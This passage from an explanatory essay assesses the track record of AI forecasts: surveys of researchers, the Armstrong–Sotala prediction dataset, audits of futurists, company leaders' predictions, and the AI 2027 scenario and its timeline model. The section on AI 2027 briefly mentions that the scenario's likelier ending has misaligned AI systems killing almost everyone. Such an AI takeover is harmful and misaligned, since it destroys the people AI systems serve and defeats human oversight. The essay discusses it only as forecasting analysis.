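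AI Impacts has defended the survey on similar grounds. It paid respondents, which gave people without strong feelings about the subject a reason to take part, and in 2023 it found that most of the groups it could compare replied at similar rates. It could compare people by characteristics such as region and career stage, but not by their prior views on AI risk. Low response rates also distort comparisons between questions less than they distort estimates of the overall level of worry.

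Grace and her colleagues warn that forecasting is hard even for people who know the technology, as VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the 2023 results. They justify the survey by arguing that governments and companies have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that the informed guesses of thousands of researchers are more useful than those of the few who happen to be quoted in the news.

The surveys still miss many of the people who work most closely with the most capable models. Portfolio reports that, according to AI Impacts, researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. If unpublished results make up much of what technical experts know and others don't, as Steinhardt's contest suggested, the surveys leave out some of the best-informed forecasters.

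Public statements by laboratory staff are a poor substitute for a survey. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom gave high probabilities of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admitted the group was unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were over-represented. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at these companies would be far more informative.

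## Public predictions by individuals and company leaders

People were publicly predicting when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone surveyed researchers about it. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted what computers would be able to do by 2000, and scientists, journalists and company founders have made predictions about AI ever since. The record is long and varied, but it is hard to use as a test of expertise because few of these people gave probabilities or said exactly what would count as success.

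### Six decades of dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had compiled it by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions, of which 95 gave some kind of date for AI with roughly human abilities.

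Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction in his collection to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used its midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the writer meant a range or a deadline. The collection includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says he counted himself as a non-expert and no longer stands by that date.

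Armstrong and Sotala tried to separate people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, from journalists, writers and amateurs. They reported 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones. About 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts expected AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Experts also disagreed with each other, often by 50 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing to the predictions.

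Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback. They also distinguished "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, for example, but their announced dates are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to forecast, and they gave the example of mathematicians, who seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters had predicted AI from the growth of computing power without showing that grind would be enough to produce it.

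Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This contradicts the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace explained, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It had a column for how people arrived at their predictions, and one option was "expert authority". This option seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' views. It applied to exactly 62 predictions.

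An AI researcher who supported a date with a model could be labelled a non-expert. This happened to Marcus Hutter, while the journalist Brad Darrach was labelled an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong, but another 30 were doubtful for other reasons, which was enough to make the result unreliable.

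By then AI Impacts had made its own comparison, which grouped people by what they worked on. It removed duplicates, survey results and some repeat predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. The median dates in this table come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and Armstrong calculated the percentages.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date of those | Share of all predictions 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
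|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but this contradicts the 2012 result less than it seems to. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people. If both kinds of AI researcher count as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of the 35 experts (37%) and 8 of the 23 non-experts (35%) expected AI in 10 to 25 years. These shares are similar because each side combines a group that favoured early dates with one that favoured later dates. Armstrong and Sotala might therefore have found the same clustering on both sides even with the right labels, though they would probably have noticed that non-experts were more likely to put AI over 75 years away (30% compared with 17%).

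Armstrong and AI Impacts also interpreted vague statements differently. Armstrong's midpoint rule could turn "within 100 years" into a prediction of 50 years. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts instead used the first year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, which in this example would be 100 years away.

Different dates don't show who was more accurate. Researchers working on AGI may have expected it sooner because they knew more, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. The groups are also tiny, so one or two more people could move the median for "others" by decades.

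### Two audits of futurists

Older predictions about technology in general can be checked because their dates have passed. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which kept him from choosing people for their successes or failures. He judged each prediction as written and gave no credit for near misses. Many were too vague or too distant to score. Of the predictions he could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

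Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored 4.5 out of nine on predictions he made in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s about the future of computing. The memos had few dates to score, but Luu thought their overall picture was remarkably accurate. He concluded that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially.

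Luu's claim is the most direct one in favour of technical expertise in the literature on individual forecasters, but his sample can't support it. He picked the good forecasters from memory, which he acknowledges may have biased the comparison, and people were easier to remember as good forecasters if they had been right. Technical expertise also doesn't explain why Caplan has the best score, because he mostly wins by taking the safe side of other people's rash bets.

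Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that would take dictation, and he predicted that such a machine would exist by 1985. He had technical knowledge, inside information and a financial stake, but according to Luu, he was wrong about his own product.

Karnofsky commissioned a similar audit from Arb Research, run by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who had earlier reviewed the evidence on superforecasters and intelligence analysts. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction, so they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and had contractors grade hundreds of predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous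 results and near misses.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions purely about technology | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014. He also predicted, incorrectly, that cubes showing three-dimensional television would be appearing by then. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor.

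All three writers had some technical training. Asimov was a biochemist, Clarke had studied physics and mathematics, and Heinlein had been a naval officer with a background in engineering. Training therefore doesn't explain why Heinlein did so much worse. We also can't tell whether it helped Asimov and Clarke, because we have no comparison group of writers without it.

Much of the gap between the two audits may come from how they graded predictions. If near misses and ambiguous results count as wrong, Asimov's accuracy falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu also complains that Arb gave credit for statements he wouldn't call predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers might make sport less interesting.

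Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. A business associate claimed that 86% of them had come true, citing a list on Wikipedia that Luu graded at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among his predictions for 2009, true or partly true ones were about as common as false ones. Among those for 2019, 52% were plainly false.

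Karnofsky and Luu also had different conclusions in mind. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and he wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was a good reason to dismiss such claims. Luu thinks Karnofsky judged the results too favorably. Whoever is right, the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of skill, because people can raise it by predicting only what is nearly certain.

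### Company leaders and a critic

The most closely watched forecasts now come from people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected several in late 2025. The table also includes a forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and the reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry.

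| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Date passed; very few experts would say it happened |
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | "100%" certain that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 | Open |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Open until the end of 2027 |
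| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term | Open until January 2029 |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | Rapid progress by AI on major unsolved mathematics | Apparently right; the most important proof awaits validation |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | "pure fantasy" | Apparently wrong |

Musk's first forecast is the only one about general intelligence whose date has passed. In spring 2026, months after his deadline, LEAP's experts did not expect their panel to agree before 2050 that AGI existed, even though their definition of AGI was less demanding than being more intelligent than every human. Musk could defend his forecast by choosing a convenient meaning of "intelligent", since AI systems already held more factual knowledge than any person.

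Amodei's deadline is more than a year away. Recent results in mathematics support his prediction. The lack of any large effect on employment is only weak evidence against it, because employers can take years to adopt a technology. It may never be clear whether he was right. A system could be better than almost everyone at most computer work and still be unable to fix a boiler, and people would disagree about whether that was "almost all things".

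Schmidt has the most striking success so far. According to Todd, he was one of the few people to foresee that AI would solve problems like the one OpenAI claimed to have solved in September 2026. OpenAI's proof still needs checking, but Todd says that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Armstrong and Sotala had used mathematics as their example of a subject where nobody could predict the next insight. Schmidt trained as a computer scientist, but he had left Google years earlier, so his success is weak evidence about the forecasts of people who currently build the best systems.

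Marcus's reply looks bad today, but a single remark doesn't show how accurate he is in general. Many forecasters who doubted that AI would quickly transform the economy have been right so far. If Marcus had given Schmidt's forecast a probability, we could at least measure how wrong he was, but "fantasy" might mean 10% or one in a million. If Schmidt's forecast is confirmed, the first would get a Brier score of 0.81 and the second almost exactly 1, the worst possible.

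Todd thinks that company leaders were almost the only group to expect too much over the past 18 months, and that they were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. This is a useful correction for short forecasts, but it allows events to take up to three times as long as predicted. If we apply it proportionally to longer forecasts, Musk would have until about the end of 2027, Amodei until late 2033 and Altman until 2037. A reader who trusts the rule could therefore believe Amodei and still expect to wait another seven years. Todd's judgement also doesn't establish whether the leaders' forecasts about general intelligence will be as accurate as their forecasts about the next product.

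### Inside information and financial interest

Company leaders, like their engineers, have inside information and a financial stake in AI progress. They also have to convince investors, customers and recruits that their technology will soon be enormously valuable. Either the information or the incentives could lead them to forecast rapid progress, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

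A prediction can be weaker evidence when the person making it stands to gain from it, even if they know as much as a disinterested insider. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI progress is about to speed up. An insider with nothing to gain would predict a speedup 90% of the time if her company's results pointed to one and 15% of the time if they didn't. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it should raise your estimate to 60%. A chief executive who is raising money might predict a speedup 90% of the time if the results pointed to one and 60% of the time if they didn't. His prediction would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise your estimate to 27%.

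Luu's essay includes good evidence that inside information can help. He joined Google in 2013 and found that trends he had thought hard to foresee, such as the importance of mobile phones, were fairly obvious from the company's internal data. In 2012, several people at Google had independently wanted it to invest heavily in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. But access to information isn't enough. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, presumably had excellent data, though he also had a rival product to sell. He said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share.

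Incentives may explain part of the older record too. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common theory that so many people put AI 15 to 25 years away because such a date makes their work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them during their careers. Their original result counted against this theory, because journalists and amateurs seemed to favour those dates as much as experts did. The data fit the theory better once the groups were corrected. About half of the AGI researchers and futurists, who gain most from interest in human-level AI, chose dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with one in eight of the "others". But if optimists tend to choose these fields, sincere forecasts could have produced the same pattern.

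Today's company leaders have chosen dates that are much riskier for their reputations. Musk, Amodei and Altman all named years when they could expect to still be running their companies, so they may have to answer for wrong predictions. That gives them some reason to be careful, although a company can raise a great deal of money before the predicted date arrives.

Some people in the industry are much less bullish. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis". So working in the industry doesn't always lead people to predict AGI soon. But Microsoft and Salesforce earn most of their money from software they already sell, so Suleyman and Benioff may have had less to gain from such predictions than Altman or Amodei.

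Todd's finding is compatible with both explanations being true. We would expect leaders with good information and a motive to exaggerate to foresee the speed-up that outsiders missed, but to name dates that were somewhat too early. Someone with no information who always predicted rapid progress would also have looked good in this period. The best way to separate these possibilities would be to ask laboratory staff for confidential probabilities, including on questions where a low answer would suit their employer, and to compare staff who own shares with staff who don't.

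### Which predictions people remember

Predictions usually become famous after a dramatic event. If 200 commentators each picked a year at random from the next 20, about ten would pick the right one, and journalists could later interview them as successful forecasters. Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's dismissal of it are newsworthy in October 2026 because of OpenAI's announcement the month before. Without that announcement, people might be quoting the same exchange as an example of hype.

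People who want to show that AI leaders can't be trusted can cite Musk's failed predictions in the same way. In both cases the reader sees a handful of forecasts and doesn't know how many others the person made. Luu avoided this problem with his futurists, as did Arb with its three writers, because both chose whom to study without first checking which predictions had come true. Nobody has published a comparable audit of everything that Amodei, Musk, Altman and Marcus have predicted about AI.

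Even a complete collection of published predictions would leave out everyone who kept quiet, and people with a surprising view have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts compared the public statements in its collection with seven surveys or sets of interviews of similar people. About half of these gave later dates than the public statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates.

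Public predictions can distort the reputation of a whole profession. AI Impacts found six from before 1980, all of them forecasting human-level AI in less than 30 years. These predictions helped give AI researchers a reputation for wild optimism. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists who answered thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction in their collection.

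## Scenarios and timeline models by technical and non-technical authors

Company leaders and critics usually predict the future of AI in a sentence or two. A few forecasters have written much longer accounts, with dates, revenues, test scores and political events, and some have built mathematical models to support their dates. Readers can check these works more fairly than scattered remarks, because each contains many predictions made at the same time, before anyone knew which would come true.

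Four works have shaped the debate: Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo and four others, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027* are scenarios, which narrate events period by period. The other two argue for a general view of AI and include some predictions.

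### How a scenario differs from a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of one event, while a scenario describes a single path through many events. Even a scenario's authors think its exact path is very unlikely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained that the team tried to get the main points right and then filled in details it knew were improbable. For instance, the team gave the AI systems in the story a specific set of goals that it thought had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right.

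A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step will be unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will leave it out every month, but there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some surprises, even though most of the specific ones it includes will turn out wrong.

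Scenarios can also mislead readers about what their authors believe. In the ending of *AI 2027* that the team considered more likely, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Yet Lifland puts the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill everyone at less than 50%, and he says many of his co-authors' estimates were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The team added a happier ending partly because they feared readers would otherwise think them too confident.

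The title caused similar confusion. When the team started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, but by publication his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. They still regarded 2027 as close to the most likely year. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median because the remaining probability is spread over later decades.

Kokotajlo sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says that writing out each step can show that a crazy-sounding idea makes sense, or that a sensible-sounding one doesn't.

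A scenario or timeline forecast deserves more trust if others can check its numbers, any model behind it works as described, and its authors state their uncertainty and correct the mistakes that critics find. Its accuracy so far also matters, although that mostly concerns the first year or two, which is the easiest part to forecast.

### Who wrote them

| Work | Authors' training and experience |
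|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Kokotajlo had been a graduate student in philosophy and researched AI forecasting |
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner studied economics, mathematics and statistics, then worked on AI safety at OpenAI |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo; Lifland, a superforecaster who had done some machine-learning research; Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a computer science student; Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger |
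| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral student in the same subject |

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most formal training in computer science and expect the slowest change. But four works are too few to show whether technical people forecast better, especially when most of the authors have mixed backgrounds. The *AI 2027* team also divided the work. Dean forecast computing power and security, and Lifland specialised in the timeline model. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which probably explains much of the scenario's popularity but little of its accuracy.

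### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. He started from models that predicted text and asked what companies would do next. He expected them to build chatbots, then have the models write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then have several models work together in "bureaucracies". Companies took roughly these steps in roughly this order. Researchers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the bureaucracies "agent frameworks". Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned his way to each step but got lucky with the exact years.

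An outside reader graded the essay's predictions for the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader judged 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) fully correct and was especially impressed that Kokotajlo had roughly predicted the size of 2024's largest training run. But the grader spent only about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

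The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical predictions did better than his predictions about society. Kokotajlo's own review supports this. He had expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into political camps, each with its own technology, and now says he was probably just wrong. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. He made technical mistakes too, such as expecting companies to train AI agents on games like Diplomacy, when they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

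This pattern fits the idea that knowledge of AI helps most with forecasts of AI itself. But Kokotajlo was not an engineer, so his success suggests people can learn much of what is useful by following the research closely. OpenAI hired him for its policy team about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* make fairer tests than his essay, because they became famous before anyone could grade them.

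### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He added up the gains he expected from more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and techniques that turn a chatbot into something more like a remote worker.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fall away. Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, chose a different prediction as the clearest miss, that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. When Harris wrote in March, the best figure was $60 billion.

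A reader reasonably objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, so the forecast was almost exactly right if it meant the whole industry, but too high if it meant a single company. Aschenbrenner's central forecast, AGI by 2027, is still unresolved.

### Grading *AI 2027*

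In *AI 2027*, AI systems do more and more programming during 2025 and 2026. By early 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has almost fully automated its coding, and China steals its best model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that within about a year AI systems far surpass people at every mental task.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

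| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The team preferred to average by category, which gave computing power less weight and made the scenario look less accurate.

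The scenario also did badly on how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. The team made its original estimate without knowing about a METR trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. A reply on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog suggests that this grade was too harsh, because AI's usefulness did increase during the year.

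In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But it had also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in which predictions it graded.

The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate in other respects. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting chips, and the team thinks it would have heard if that had happened. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal hackers, a standard the team doubts OpenAI and Anthropic have met. The team's largest numerical error was expecting much more public attention to AI than one survey shows. But the team was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, since a recent analysis puts the gap at about seven.

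People outside the project seem to have commented on these grades more than they have produced their own. One reader of the February grading said he would have guessed 75–80%. Another got 70% from ChatGPT, which had started from the team's own 65%. Even in the discussion of an outside assessment at Second Thoughts, readers and one of the *AI 2027* authors debated the project's scores. The author added that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and that valuations were now about on track.

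The revenue and valuation figures come from the companies and their investors, so the team had little room to interpret them in its own favor. It had much more freedom in estimating how much AI speeds up research, which matters more to the scenario.

All these predictions concern the least dramatic part of the scenario. Someone who expected progress to level off in 2027 could have made most of the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. The predictions' accuracy so far is therefore weak evidence for the sudden acceleration that follows, and weaker still for the extinction ending.

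### Grading the forecast of slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to have large effects that take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish using AI from relying on it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

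Nobody seems to have graded their essay prediction by prediction. That would be hard, because they gave few dated quantities and a forecast about decades can't be proved wrong for years. As they would expect, AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment, but Kokotajlo expected that too. In his 2021 essay, he predicted that AI would add nothing to economic growth by 2026, and *AI 2027* puts the upheaval in 2027 and later. The lack of large economic effects so far therefore hardly favours either side.

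AI's popularity is slightly better evidence against slow change. When Collier suggested that people with early timelines underestimate how long things take in the physical world, Kokotajlo agreed about chip factories but not in general. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, and he says it is billions. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. But Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly interested in how deeply organisations come to depend on AI, which user numbers measure poorly.

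Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The best AI systems have so far roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, so this prediction still holds, though it may soon prove wrong.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Alongside *AI 2027*, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published a model of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The most thorough criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by the blogger titotal (2025), a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it.

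The simpler version of the model uses METR's 80% time horizon, the same measure used in LEAP. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster chose a horizon that would indicate a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model then calculates when the trend will reach the chosen horizon.

The forecast depends on how the time horizon grows. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that growth slows.

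With accelerating growth, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

total time = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never reaches it. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. In general, the limit is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, here 4.5 ÷ 0.1.

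The table compares the two kinds of growth, leaving out the model's other adjustments and counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Months after April 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million years |

The forecasters' disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires has much less effect on their timelines if growth accelerates. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, and reaching it takes 28 months longer with steady doubling but only about eight months longer with accelerating growth.

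The starting level also makes little difference. If AI systems in 2025 could do only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, the accelerating curve would need only eight extra months to reach Lifland's threshold, compared with more than 13 extra years under steady doubling. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, and the single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

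The result depends instead on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if the reduction were 5%, and after 30 months if it were 15%. The original model used a range of values for the first doubling time but a single value for the reduction, and titotal could find no good reason for choosing 10%.

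As titotal acknowledges, a formula that eventually gives infinity can still be a good approximation before then. Lifland told Filan that growth in AI's time horizon should accelerate because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. He also thinks a system able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. But titotal doubts that extending the horizon gets easier in this way, because AI systems have far fewer examples of longer tasks to learn from.

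Even if Lifland is right, his argument doesn't establish when the horizon will become infinite. When Filan asked why this should happen in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland said the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had chosen the shape mainly from his intuitions about how much harder longer tasks are, giving some weight to past data.

### Other faults and the authors' reply

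The critique by titotal also pointed out that both kinds of growth include a further speed-up as AI helps with AI research, so even the "steady" version accelerates. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the model implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress in algorithms only 3–30% faster.

The team widely shared a graph that did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The team also left out the two earliest data points, which would have made the curve look worse.

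The team's preferred version of the model was also misleading. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench's research problems to estimate when AI would beat the best human experts, but the simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen themselves. titotal first said the write-up left these dates out, then apologised after finding them in a table, but still thought most readers would get the wrong impression.

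Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days. They paid titotal $500, agreed to correct the graph and several explanations, and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgement where there was no data, since a model without any unmeasured factors would omit much of what matters. Lifland's revised model put the median arrival of superhuman coders at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

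Other commentators were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes required the forecasts to match past data too closely. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of the criticisms but argues that imperfect models are still useful for making decisions. I find both points reasonable, but neither addresses titotal's complaint that the forecasts' graphs and code made personal judgements look like measurements.

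The critic found these faults using expertise in building and testing computer models, and the calculation above doesn't require knowing how to train an AI system. Lifland also credits another reader, Peter Johnson, with spotting problems earlier.

### Whether a faulty model can give a good forecast

A forecast can be accurate even if the model published with it is wrong. The date in *AI 2027* began as Kokotajlo's own estimate. Lifland told Filan that the team did most of its timeline modelling late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The model served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The model's faults therefore remove some of the evidence for 2027, but they don't show that Kokotajlo's estimate was bad.

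Lifland also allowed for mistakes he had not yet found. His model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own estimate was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that the later date now looks more accurate, so adjusting the model's result by judgement seems to have improved his forecast.

Different models can also make similar forecasts for a while. In May 2026, thirteen months after April 2025, the two curves in the table are half an hour apart. The Mythos preview's horizon that month was 3 hours 6 minutes, longer than either curve predicted. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks. It suggests that progress was faster than one doubling every 4.5 months, but not that doublings will keep getting shorter until the horizon is infinite.

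To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend using METR's 11 data points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Two reached Jurkovic's threshold, a time horizon of a month and a half, by mid-2026. Both look far too fast, because the longest measured horizon was about three hours in May. One of these two was the *AI 2027* model's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's median settings and the research speed-up included.

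In a comparison more favorable to the forecast, the AI Futures Project found that time horizons in 2025 grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect graph, which is what most readers saw.

### How the team revised its model

The team's dates got later during 2025. Then, in the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone, which is a little easier than a superhuman coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

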